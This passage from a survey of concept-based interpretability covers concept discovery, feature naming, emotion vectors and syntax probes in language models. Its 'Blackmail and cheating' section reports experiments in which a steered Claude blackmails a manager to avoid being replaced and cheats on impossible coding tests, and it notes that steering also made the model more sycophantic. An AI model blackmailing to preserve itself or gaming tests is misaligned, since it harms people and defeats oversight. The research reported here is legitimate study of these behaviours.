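ConceptX describes how a network arranges words but doesn't test whether any output depends on that arrangement. A cluster that merely accompanies the decisive words can mislead someone who wants to know why a classifier called a review negative. In *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a review that calls a film "a hot mess". Because "hot" often occurs with "mess", a discovery method may offer "weather" as a reason for the negative label, although removing that concept wouldn't change the prediction.

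Their method, HI-Concept, searches for ten directions in the classifier's second-to-last layer. Let p(x) be the list of concept values for a text x. A small network g rebuilds the activations from those values, and the remainder of the classifier, h, turns the rebuilt activations into a prediction. Training makes this prediction resemble the original one, makes the rebuilt activations resemble the originals and keeps the concepts distinct. It also includes a causality loss:

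L = − Σ | h(g(p(x) without concept i)) − h(g(p(x))) |

The sum runs over texts and a selection of concepts. The minus sign means that training lowers the loss by finding concepts whose removal changes the prediction more.

Zhao and colleagues mainly compared their method with ConceptSHAP, an earlier method with a similar design but no causality loss. They tested both on IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, and AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. The table gives the share of the classifier's predictions that each method recovered, and the average change in that share, in percentage points, when one concept was removed.

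| Classifier and data | Method | Predictions recovered | Change without one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | ConceptSHAP | 95.8% | 0.1 |
| BERT, IMDB | HI-Concept | 93.0% | 9.0 |
| BERT, AG News | ConceptSHAP | 93.5% | 4.4 |
| BERT, AG News | HI-Concept | 99.9% | 10.5 |
| Llama 7B, IMDB | ConceptSHAP | 18.8% | 1.6 |
| Llama 7B, IMDB | HI-Concept | 87.9% | 28.7 |
| Llama 7B, AG News | ConceptSHAP | 17.0% | 2.8 |
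| Llama 7B, AG News | HI-Concept | 81.5% | 27.8 |

The paper highlights the increase from 2.8 to 27.8 points for Llama, a language model. But ConceptSHAP recovered only 17% of Llama's predictions on AG News, so removing a concept could cause little further loss. The results for BERT are a fairer comparison. On one dataset, IMDB, all four rival methods recovered more of BERT's predictions than HI-Concept did, up to 98.7% for simple clustering.

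More fundamentally, the causality loss can change g as well as the concepts. Suppose two concept values are both 1 for every positive review and 0 for every negative one. The network g could copy the first value and ignore the second, or it could predict "positive" only when both are 1. Both versions reproduce the classifier's predictions perfectly. In the first, removing the second concept has no effect, while in the second, removing either concept turns every positive review negative. The loss favours the second version even though the classifier is the same, so a large effect may mean only that g is fragile.

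An experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that this happens. They inserted concepts one at a time, starting with the most important, and expected a gradual improvement. In the plotted AG News results for T5, another language model, the first five HI-Concept concepts recovered none of the predictions, six recovered half, and seven recovered 99%. The concepts seem to work only in combination, which makes it difficult to give any of them a separate meaning.

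The words and topics from HI-Concept helped people predict which category BERT had assigned to each of 100 news articles. Participants were right 72.5% of the time without help, 68.5% with ConceptSHAP and 80.5% with HI-Concept. Some of this improvement may have little to do with how the classifier works, because anyone who sees "bush", "eu" and "china" as keywords can guess that the category was "world news".

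### Names written by language models

Users must still work out what a concept means from its keywords. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models for this step. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers collect passages in which a feature is active, mark the activations, and ask a language model for a short description of the feature. A language model then uses only the description to predict how active the feature will be at each token of other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

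The score depends on which passages the test uses. Suppose a feature has a value of 8 at the word "bank" in passages about rivers and 0 everywhere else, and the language model has named it "the word bank". If the test consists of two river banks and six unrelated words, the name predicts every value correctly and scores 1. If we replace two of the unrelated words with financial banks, the name predicts 8 for all four banks, and the correlation falls to 0.58. The name "river banks" would still score 1. A good test therefore needs passages that resemble the examples but lack the concept.

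Sun and colleagues' own method, ECO-Concept, also uses the descriptions during training. It builds a new classifier on top of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, with 20 concepts that compete for the tokens of a text. A concept's value is the sum of its attention over all tokens, and a linear layer predicts the class from these values alone. This makes ECO-Concept a concept bottleneck model, though nobody chooses its concepts beforehand.

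After a first round of training, GPT-4o sees the ten strongest examples of each concept and either summarises them or declares the concept meaningless. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, uses the summary to mark the relevant tokens in 100 further examples, with a value between 0 and 1 for each token. If A is the concept's attention to the tokens and S the marks, the additional loss for that concept is

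importance × average of ‖A − S‖²

Training moves each concept's attention towards the words that fit its description, giving more weight to important concepts. For a meaningless concept, all the marks are zero, so the loss reduces its attention everywhere. The process repeats until the descriptions stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

ECO-Concept lost little or no accuracy compared with an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. Both classified 93.7% of IMDB reviews and 94.1% of AG News articles correctly. Between 60% and 85% of ECO-Concept's concepts had a clear meaning, depending on the dataset.

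A language model's evaluation of concepts is unreliable when the model helped to train them, so the studies with people matter more. In one study, 42 participants tried to pick out the text that didn't belong among four highlighted examples. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With ECO-Concept, participants succeeded between 70% and 90% of the time, depending on the dataset, and they did better than with three other discovery methods on all seven datasets. In a separate study, participants mostly agreed with the language models' summaries, with average ratings between 4.1 and 4.6 out of 5.

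Another 24 people tried to predict the classifier's answers. On beer reviews they were right 80.8% of the time without explanations and 98.3% with ECO-Concept's. On AG News the figures were 70.8% and 86.7%. With Cockatiel, which factorises the activations of an already trained classifier, they were right 96.7% of the time on beer reviews and 83.3% on AG News. For each dataset, Sun and colleagues used 20 texts and had three people answer each question, giving 60 answers per method. ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel is therefore one correct answer on beer reviews and two on AG News. The explanations also showed how much each concept contributed to the classes, so participants could often infer the answer from these contributions without understanding the concepts.

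### Comparison with simpler tools

Discovery and naming take a lot of computation, which is worthwhile only if simpler tools can't do the same job. AxBench compares how well methods detect a concept in a text and how well they make a language model write about it. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers across two versions of Gemma 2, an open language model. The concepts were names that a language model had given to features of existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), as listed on the website Neuronpedia. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contain it and difficult counterexamples in which a related word has another meaning, as with the money-lending banks above.

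To evaluate steering, another language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the user's instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single zero makes the score zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
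|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The best detector, also one of the simplest, subtracts the average activation of texts without the concept from the average activation of texts with it, and uses the result as a direction. This is even simpler than a CAV, which needs a trained classifier. Unlike an SAE, which finds its features without labels, this method needs labelled examples of each concept, but Wu and colleagues needed only 144 generated texts per concept.

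Much of the SAE's failure at detection comes from its features' names. When Wu and colleagues chose a feature using the labelled examples instead of the names, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE often had a suitable feature, but selecting by name picked a different one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic names tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The names don't explain the SAE's failure at steering, however, because the features chosen using examples steered slightly worse.

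Word counts scored 0.914 without using the network, so the concepts in this test are largely recognisable from vocabulary. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found anything beyond words. The linear probe detects concepts almost perfectly, but adding its direction hardly steers the model, so a direction that is good for recognising a concept may have little effect on what the model writes.

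Kantamneni and colleagues drew 113 yes-or-no tasks from existing datasets rather than generated texts. The tasks included judging whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task they trained probes on the last token's activations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Their SAE probes could use only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two answers. They hoped that a few meaningful features would generalise better than thousands of raw activations, especially when training data was scarce or unreliable.

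To test this, they tried several kinds of probe on each task, kept the one that did best on validation data, and checked whether including SAE probes among the options improved results on new data. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. Including them also brought no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one of the two answers was much more common than the other. When up to half of the labels were wrong, SAE probes did no better than ordinary ones in a direct comparison. They often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

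Using only the last token is a possible explanation, since a feature for "living room" may be active at those words but not at the end of the sentence. SAE probes did look promising when Kantamneni and colleagues combined several tokens, but improved ordinary probes achieved similar results.

Descriptions of the features helped somewhat in choosing which ones to use. Kantamneni and colleagues had one language model describe the eight features in a probe and another rank the descriptions by relevance. In a task about whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", the ranking put "mentions of living rooms" first and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last. Using only the top feature raised the probe's score on altered texts by 0.024 in this task and by 0.052 in a task on questions and answers, where 1 is a perfect score. For a third task, they conclude that all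 eight features were needed.

Jørgensen and Hansen replied to AxBench with a different way of naming features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of tokens in a post at which it was active, and looked for a tag that this share predicts. Their matching score penalises false alarms more than an ordinary F1 score does, about ten times as much when 1% of posts have the tag. After discarding rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs per forum.

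They then steered Gemma 2 by fixing a feature at a high value. They added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct before passing the activations on, so inserting the SAE did not itself change the output. In the Whisper experiments, inserting the SAE had been enough to alter the output. With tags from several forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but lower than written instructions.

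The comparison with LoRA is weaker because the two scores were measured on different concepts. Wu and colleagues measured the LoRA score on the Neuronpedia names, while Jørgensen and Hansen steered towards Stack Exchange tags that they had selected for matching a feature well. Written instructions also scored higher with the tags, possibly because the tags were simpler, and LoRA might have scored higher with them too. AxBench is the more relevant test for a user who has their own concept in mind, since the SAE may have no feature for it.

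The reply is more convincing about names. Only the rating for including the concept depends on the name, and on that rating features with tags came close to written instructions, while features with Neuronpedia names were far behind. This held even when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the step that selects features by their effect on the output. The tags came only from when a feature was active, yet raising the feature made the model write about the same topic. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and don't recommend it for everyday use, but they consider it a good way to check whether a feature's name is right.

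## Emotions in language models

A topic such as baseball has its own vocabulary, but a passage can convey fear without using the word or a synonym. For example, readers infer fear when a woman's hands shake as she opens a letter. Emotions still have advantages as concepts for text, because everyone has names for them, psychologists have collected ratings of those names, and labelled data exists, as in the speech datasets that Zhang and Hain used.

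Unlike topics, emotions vary in intensity, from mild unease to terror, and belong to someone. In "the hero's grief left me cold", the character feels grief and the writer feels indifference, while a reader may feel something else, such as annoyance. With a chatbot, the emotion could also belong to the persona it adopts in its replies.

### Negative sentiment in abuse filters

Sentiment, the coarsest emotional concept, only distinguishes positive from negative. Insults usually sound negative, so a classifier that filters abusive posts may learn to treat negativity itself as abuse. It would then give "I feel worthless today" a high abuse score, although the sentence insults nobody.

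*Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) describes a TCAV test for this mistake in a RoBERTa-based toxicity classifier. Earlier that year, in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022), Nejadgholi and colleagues had adapted TCAV to such classifiers to compare their sensitivity to explicit and implicit racism about COVID-19. Labelling a separate test set for each would have cost too much, whereas TCAV needed only a small set of hand-picked examples.

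In the sentiment test, each CAV is the average of the activations for several examples of the concept, so it also contains whatever all texts have in common. Suppose a layer has two activations, neutral texts average (10, 0), negative ones average (10, 1), and the gradient of the toxicity score is (0.5, −1). The two kinds of text differ only by (0, 1), and the product of the gradient with that difference is −1, so negativity lowers the score. But the product with the average for negative texts is 4, which wrongly suggests that negativity raises the score. Comparison with neutral texts, whose average gives a product of 5, reveals the error. The control concepts in *Towards Procedural Fairness* are therefore essential. A follow-up, *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships* (2023), returned to the original procedure of training a linear classifier against random texts,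 which largely avoids the problem.

### Directions from 200,000 short stories

A toxicity classifier outputs a single score, but a chatbot writes whole replies. An emotion could affect both the tone of those replies and the decisions in them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial language model made by their employer, Anthropic (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

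They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. This makes about 205,000 stories. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activations for each story from the 50th token onwards, because the emotion should be clear by then. The vector for emotion e is

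vₑ = (average over the stories about e) − (average over all emotions)

This is close to the difference of averages that did well at detection in AxBench. They then removed the main directions in which activations vary among emotionless dialogues, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

Such a vector may represent topic or style instead of emotion. Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the effect of topic should mostly cancel out in the subtraction. Style is a bigger problem because one model wrote all the stories, and it tends to reuse details. In two of the five published samples for "nervous", someone wipes sweaty palms on their jeans, and characters do the same in the samples for "guilty" and "desperate". The vectors may partly represent such stock gestures.

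### Emotions without emotion words

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore tested the vectors on other kinds of text. They wrote 12 user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. In the message for "afraid", someone is breaking into the user's apartment and the user's phone is almost dead. The vectors mostly responded to the messages written for their emotions, even though these messages don't include details like sweaty palms. The "loving" vector responded to all 12, perhaps because Claude tends to reply with sympathy.

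In a stricter test, two versions of a message differed by only one digit, so a detector of emotion words would respond to both in the same way. In the message, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the dose rose from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector became more active in late layers, most of all just before Claude's reply. Early layers showed no clear difference, so the network must combine the dose with the rest of the message after those layers. With other messages of this kind, the activations changed gradually with the number, so the vectors reflect the degree of an emotion to some extent.

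Negation gave a similar result. In early layers, the vector for an emotion was active at the emotion word whether the user claimed or denied feeling that emotion. In late layers, its activation fell to almost zero when the user denied the feeling.

Sofroniew and colleagues also examined how the 171 vectors are arranged, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first direction accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy. The second accounted for 15% and separated quiet emotions from excited ones. Psychologists use the same two dimensions, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), to describe human emotions. Across 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first direction had a correlation of 0.81 with rated valence, and the second had a correlation of 0.66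 with rated arousal.

This arrangement is weaker evidence about the network than it may seem, because Sofroniew and colleagues expect that a simple program for turning words into vectors would produce a similar one. They treat the result as a sanity check. The tests with unnamed emotions give stronger evidence about the network.

### Whose emotion the vectors follow

The user who took too much Tylenol feels great, so the "terrified" vector can't represent their mood. It could represent the tone of the coming reply or an assessment of the danger. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that call for a reply with a different emotion from the user's, such as a complaint about a useless answer. The vectors' activations at the colon before the reply hardly correlated with those at the end of the user's message (0.11), but they predicted the activations during the reply better than the end-of-message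 activations did (0.87 against 0.59). The vectors therefore seem to represent the emotion of whoever is speaking or about to speak.

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write dialogues between a person and an AI, with a randomly chosen emotion for each. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, almost perpendicular set for the other speaker's emotion. Both sets stayed nearly the same whether the person or the AI was speaking, and when generic names replaced "Human" and "Assistant". They found no directions specific to the Assistant, Claude's own persona.

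The directions for the other speaker's emotions also seem to encode the current speaker's reaction to them. The direction for "the other speaker is angry" was most similar to the current speaker's directions for "sorry" and "guilty", and adding it to the activations made Claude apologise to a user who had only said hello.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state in a language model, similar to a mood that stays with a person when the subject changes. They trained a classifier on texts in which a character shows an emotion, hides it or has no occasion to express it. On held-out texts, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of text, compared with 6.7% for guessing. But its activations were very low in ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most contained little recognisable emotion. The held-out texts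 came from the same generator as the training texts, so the classifier could have succeeded by learning that generator's patterns.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that their emotion vectors are local, meaning that they represent the emotion relevant to the next few words. The model might still represent a lasting mood in a form that a linear method misses, or it might use attention to retrieve the mood from earlier tokens when needed.

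Sofroniew and colleagues had more success with hidden emotions, although the result differed from what they were looking for. Vectors computed from text about characters who conceal an emotion were active on phrases such as "I am not angry" where anger seemed likely. When they steered the model with the vector for hidden desperation, a character whose marriage was failing replied, "I'm not desperate. I'm just a little down." The vector appears to represent denying an emotion, which is also a concept people recognise.

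### Steering preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the emotion vectors affect Claude's choices by asking it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to have higher ratings (correlation 0.71). There were clear exceptions. "Work on something you find genuinely boring" had one of the higher values for "blissful" but a low rating, while the most popular activity, admitting uncertainty, had a value near zero.

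They then steered the descriptions of half the activities with 35 emotion vectors, one at a time. "Blissful" raised the ratings of these activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that would otherwise be chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Vectors that had correlated positively with preference tended to raise the ratings, and those that had correlated negatively tended to lower them. Merely disturbing the network wouldn't produce this pattern, since all 35 vectors had the same strength.

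However, the steering strength was 0.5, so the added vector was half as long as a typical activation. Across the 64 activities, the unsteered values for "blissful" ranged only from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are cosine similarities, like most of the values in the study, steering moved the activations about nine times the width of that range.

Claude's descriptions suggest that the steering was too strong. Without steering, Claude refused to help when asked what it is like to defraud elderly people. With "blissful" at 0.3, it called the fraud a delightful activity, and at 0.5 it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Claude may therefore have chosen some activities because the steering made it read them as different ones, not because it preferred the originals.

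### Blackmail and cheating

The best-known experiments used a tenth of that strength. One tests whether Claude will resort to blackmail. Claude plays an email assistant at a company and learns that another system is about to replace it and that Kyle, the manager in charge, is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the situation as a test so often that it never blackmailed him. In the other experiment, Claude has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can cheat by using a formula that works only for evenly spaced numbers, because the tests contain no other kind.

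| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" (0.05) | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" (0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" (0.05) | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" (0.05) | 66% | 100% |

The second result also appeared across a set of seven impossible programming tasks, where the model cheated about 5% of the time with strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time with strong steering towards it.

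These results also bear on the objection about style. When steering towards "desperate" made Claude cheat, its reasoning showed no clear signs of desperation. Steering away from "calm" also made Claude cheat, but it did change the tone, producing outbursts in capital letters.

The increases in blackmail are better evidence than the decreases, because blackmail requires Claude to combine information from several emails into a plan, and many kinds of disturbance could interrupt that. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced it. Strong steering towards "angry" did too, because Claude told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the emotion vectors with each other and with no steering. It would also be useful to compare them with random directions of the same length and with a direction for urgency without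 emotion, since the "desperate" vector makes words such as "urgent" more likely. Testing a written instruction to act desperately, the kind of steering that worked best in AxBench, would show whether the vector has effects that the instruction doesn't.

It is also unclear whether Kyle's desperation or the Assistant's leads to the blackmail. The "desperate" vector was very active on an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep his secret. Sofroniew and colleagues steered throughout the test, and if this included the emails, Kyle may have seemed easier to blackmail. However, Claude writes in the steered transcripts that threatening Kyle is its only chance to survive, which suggests that the Assistant's desperation matters more. Steering only while Claude writes its reply would help separate the two explanations.

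One drawback of steering Claude towards "calm" was that it became more likely to agree with users' implausible claims. Steering towards "happy" and "loving" had the same effect. Steering away from these emotions made its replies harsher.

Language models other than Claude also have emotion directions. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports steering three open language models so that they assigned a chosen emotion to a text. This worked more than 80% of the time for most emotions, in English and other languages, with little change in the text's meaning. Changing how a model classifies an emotion is easier than changing a decision such as whether to blackmail someone.

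### Representing an emotion and having one

Sofroniew and colleagues call their finding "functional emotions", meaning that Claude behaves somewhat like a person influenced by an emotion and that internal representations of emotion concepts cause this. They stress that this doesn't imply any feeling. A novelist also needs an idea of desperation to write a desperate character, without having to feel desperate. They argue that even if this is role-play, Claude acts through the character it plays, so whatever drives the character also drives Claude's behaviour.

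Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. They point out that brain imaging has found no consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so a consistent vector for fear looks more like the learned meaning of a word than an emotion. But averaging activations over 1,200 stories always produces a single vector, however much the activations differ from story to story. The method therefore can't show that fear has one fixed pattern in Claude, or that Claude differs from the brain in this respect.

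Goldenberg and Gross's second argument is stronger. Fear changes what people say, but it also narrows their attention and speeds up their decisions. They see no such reorganisation in Claude, whose computation has the same fixed structure for every token. But the attention weights within that structure depend on the activations, so an emotion vector could change which earlier words the network draws on. Researchers could test this by comparing the attention weights with and without steering by that vector.

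Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, asks what would count as a functional equivalent of pleasant and unpleasant states. He accepts that the emotion vectors meet some minimal conditions: they distinguish positive from negative, vary in strength, and respond to situations even when no one asks Claude how it feels. But a preference, a judgement that something is bad, or an actor's idea of a character's pain could meet the same conditions.

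He also discusses an experiment by Han and colleagues that didn't use emotional stories. They trained a small open model to move through a text maze where one emoji brought a reward and another a penalty. Steering the model along the direction of activations typical of the penalty made it refuse more often and report less confidence in its answers, and had the same effect on copies that hadn't been trained on the maze. The style of emotional stories can't explain this direction. But it had little in common with the valence direction of the emotion vectors (a cosine similarity of 0.12), so the two may represent different things.

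Williams holds that a pleasant state should make whoever has it seek more of what caused it, and an unpleasant state should make them seek less. He notes that Sofroniew and colleagues never steered along the valence direction. Their preference experiment comes closest, but in it they changed the description of an activity before Claude chose, not Claude's state during the activity. A more direct test would be to steer along the valence direction during a task that Claude is free to abandon, and count how often Claude stops.

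## Sentence constructions in language models

An emotion vector is an average over whole stories, so it doesn't depend on any one arrangement of words. A construction is a sentence pattern with its own form and a meaning that its words don't have by themselves. In "What did she buy?", the word "what" is the object of "buy" but comes at the front of the sentence, leaving the place after the verb empty. "The more, the better" is a comparative correlative, which expresses that one quantity rises with another, although none of its words means "if" or "rise". "She sneezed the napkin off the table" follows the caused-motion pattern. "Sneeze" doesn't normally describe moving an object, so the idea that the napkin moved comes from the pattern.

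A program that handles only the words can lose this meaning. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) gives DeepL's translations of a similar sentence, "She sneezed the foam off her cappuccino". The German version means roughly "She sneezed her cappuccino's foam", which leaves out that the foam came off the drink.

Constructions are hard for concept methods because one can't collect examples by searching for a word. Word counts did well in AxBench, but they can't distinguish "The harder the two cats fight" from "The harder two fight the cats". Both contain the same six words, but only the first is half of a comparative correlative. Searching for a sequence of parts of speech doesn't work either. "She ate the cake on the table" has a verb, an object and a preposition in the same order as "She sneezed the napkin off the table", but the eating doesn't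 move the cake onto the table.

### Swapping activations between paired sentences

The usual solution is the minimal pair, two sentences that differ as little as possible except that only one has the concept. The Alberti bass experiment lacked such pairs, but in text they are often easy to write. For example:

- "I know who the man liked" can end there, because "who" is the object of "liked".
- "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him".

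A linear classifier trained on many such pairs would show whether the activations contain the difference. Swapping activations, or activation patching, tests whether the network uses it. A researcher runs the "who" sentence through the network and records the activation at one layer and one word, such as "the". The researcher then runs the "that" sentence, replaces its activation at the same layer and word with the recorded one, and runs the remaining layers. If the network now gives a full stop a higher probability than "him", something in the recorded activation affects whether the network predicts an object. The word "the" is the same in both sentences, so attention must have brought that information from "who".

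One can measure the effect by how much the swap changes the odds between the two continuations:

ODDS = log [ (p("him") / p(".") before the swap) × (p(".") / p("him") after the swap) ]

Suppose "him" has a probability of 0.20 and the full stop 0.02 before the swap, and 0.05 and 0.10 after it. The odds of "him" against the full stop fall from 10 to 0.5, a factor of 20, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. If the swap had no effect, the logarithm would be zero.

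A whole activation contains a great deal besides the missing object, so this doesn't show how the network encodes the difference. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) changes only one direction. If b is the activation in the "that" sentence, s the one in the "who" sentence and a a direction of length 1, the new activation is

b + (s · a − b · a) a

With b = (1, 2), s = (6, 2) and a = (0.6, 0.8), the two activations lie 2.2 and 5.2 along a. The difference is 3, so the new activation is (1, 2) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 4.4). It lies 5.2 along a, like s, and its component perpendicular to a is the same as in b. Training adjusts only a, not the network, so that the swap changes the prediction as reliably as possible, whereas a CAV only has to separate the examples.

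### Seven ways to displace an object

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) uses DAS to test an old idea in linguistics, that constructions which look different can share an underlying structure. In all seven constructions, an object comes earlier in the sentence than usual. Linguists call the displaced phrase the filler and its usual position, now empty, the gap. The table shows one pair for each construction and how many examples Boguraev and colleagues found in a collection of 16,622 English sentences from the web.

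| Construction | With / without a filler | Expected next | Examples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question after "know" | I know who / that the man liked | . / him | 308, with the next row |
| Embedded question after "wonder" | I wonder who / if the man liked | . / him | see above |
| Direct question | Who did the man like / Did the man like | ? / him | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who / and the man liked | was / him | 504 |
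| Cleft | It was the boy / clear that the man liked | . / the boy | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who / That the man liked | was / it | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked / Actually, the man liked | . / the boy | 6 |

Boguraev and colleagues studied three Pythia language models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and found similar results in all three. They used sentences built from templates, in which the displaced object was a person half the time and a thing the other half, as in "I know what the man built". They learned a separate direction for each layer and each word from the filler to the verb. They trained each direction on six constructions and also tested it on the seventh.

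The next table gives the average ODDS at the best layer of the smallest model, calculated from the coefficients of their regression. "Same type" means that training and test sentences both displaced a person or both displaced a thing.

| Place of the swap | Trained constructions, same type | New construction, same type | Trained constructions, other type | New construction, other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
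| Filler | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| "the" | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Noun | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Verb | 11.6 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

The directions clearly transfer to constructions they weren't trained on. At "the", a direction still changed the odds by a factor of about 12 on a new construction. But the type of object often matters more than the construction. At the verb, a direction works better on a new construction with the same type of object than on one it was trained on with the other type. Standard accounts of these constructions don't predict this, since "who" and "what" behave alike in them.

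The values at the verb need careful interpretation, because the network is about to produce the next word there. A direction in a late layer could simply represent "a full stop instead of 'him'", which would suit most of the constructions but work less well when the alternative changes from "him" to "it". Boguraev and colleagues controlled for this with pairs such as "some man ran" and "that boy liked", which have the same continuations but no displaced object. Transfer to these pairs was significantly lower, so the direction doesn't only represent the next word.

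This control shows little before the verb because its sentences differ there only in interchangeable words such as "last night" and "yesterday", so there is almost nothing for a swap to copy. A second control has a real difference at the start of its sentences: "The boy that the man liked" needs "is", while "The boys that the man liked" needs "are". Transfer to this control was also significantly lower.

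The directions did less well with longer sentences. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the displaced object "who" belongs to "liked". Directions learned from short sentences worked up to "nurse", before anything shows that the sentence will be longer. The effect dropped at "said" and recovered gradually up to "liked". Boguraev and colleagues point out that the short sentences never contained verbs like "said", which may explain the drop. Either way, the network must carry the information that an object is missing across "said that", and the learned directions capture this information poorly.

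### Common constructions as models for rare ones

Boguraev and colleagues also trained directions on one construction at a time, to see which constructions transfer to others and which receive transfer. Rarer constructions tended to receive more transfer, and more common ones tended to transfer slightly more to others. Their explanation is that common constructions appear often enough in training for a network to develop a way of processing them, which it then reuses for rare constructions that resemble them.

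Relative clauses and topicalization don't fit this pattern. Relative clauses are the most common construction but transferred little to the others, and topicalization is among the rarest but received little transfer. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to a lack of similarity to the other constructions. Transfer was indeed stronger between constructions that shared properties, such as the type of filler or the kind of phrase they were embedded in. But there were only seven constructions, and often only one of them has a given property. For example, only topicalization has an ordinary noun phrase as its filler, so the data can't separate the effect of that property from the effects of topicalization's other unique features.

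Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, swapped activations in versions of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model saved during training. The effect of the swaps was close to its final level after 4,000 of 143,000 training steps for embedded questions, but was still below its final level after 10,000 steps for pseudo-clefts. By the end of training, both constructions used the same parts of the network. This fits the idea that the model learns common constructions first, though it doesn't prove that it builds on them to handle pseudo-clefts.

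Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, got the opposite result in a smaller network. They applied DAS to a model trained on about 100 million words, an estimate of what a child has heard by the age of 12. They expected directions to transfer from direct questions to the much rarer topicalization. The ODDS for this transfer was 6.2, compared with 7.8 from topicalization to questions and about 10 within one construction. The difference between the two transfers disappeared with further training. The weak transfer into topicalization does agree with the exception that Boguraev and colleagues found, so similarity may matter more than frequency for this pair.

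### Recognising a pattern and using its meaning

These experiments test form, since the network only has to detect whether an object is missing. The comparative correlative also has a meaning that can be tested. In *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022) studied its form and meaning in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a later network of the same family.

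To test for the form, they trained linear probes on averaged activations. They considered true minimal pairs impossible to find for this construction, so they changed the word order, as in the sentences about cats. The probes distinguished the two orders from the third layer on in all three networks. On varied sentences from the web, their accuracy was at least 80% from the middle layers on. ConceptX had found most of its clusters for grammatical roles in higher layers, but a probe can detect information that clustering misses.

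As with movement in video, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that the success of syntax probes at recovering sentence structure from a model didn't explain how well that model did on the BLiMP benchmark. BLiMP contains 67,000 minimal pairs, and a model should give the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability.

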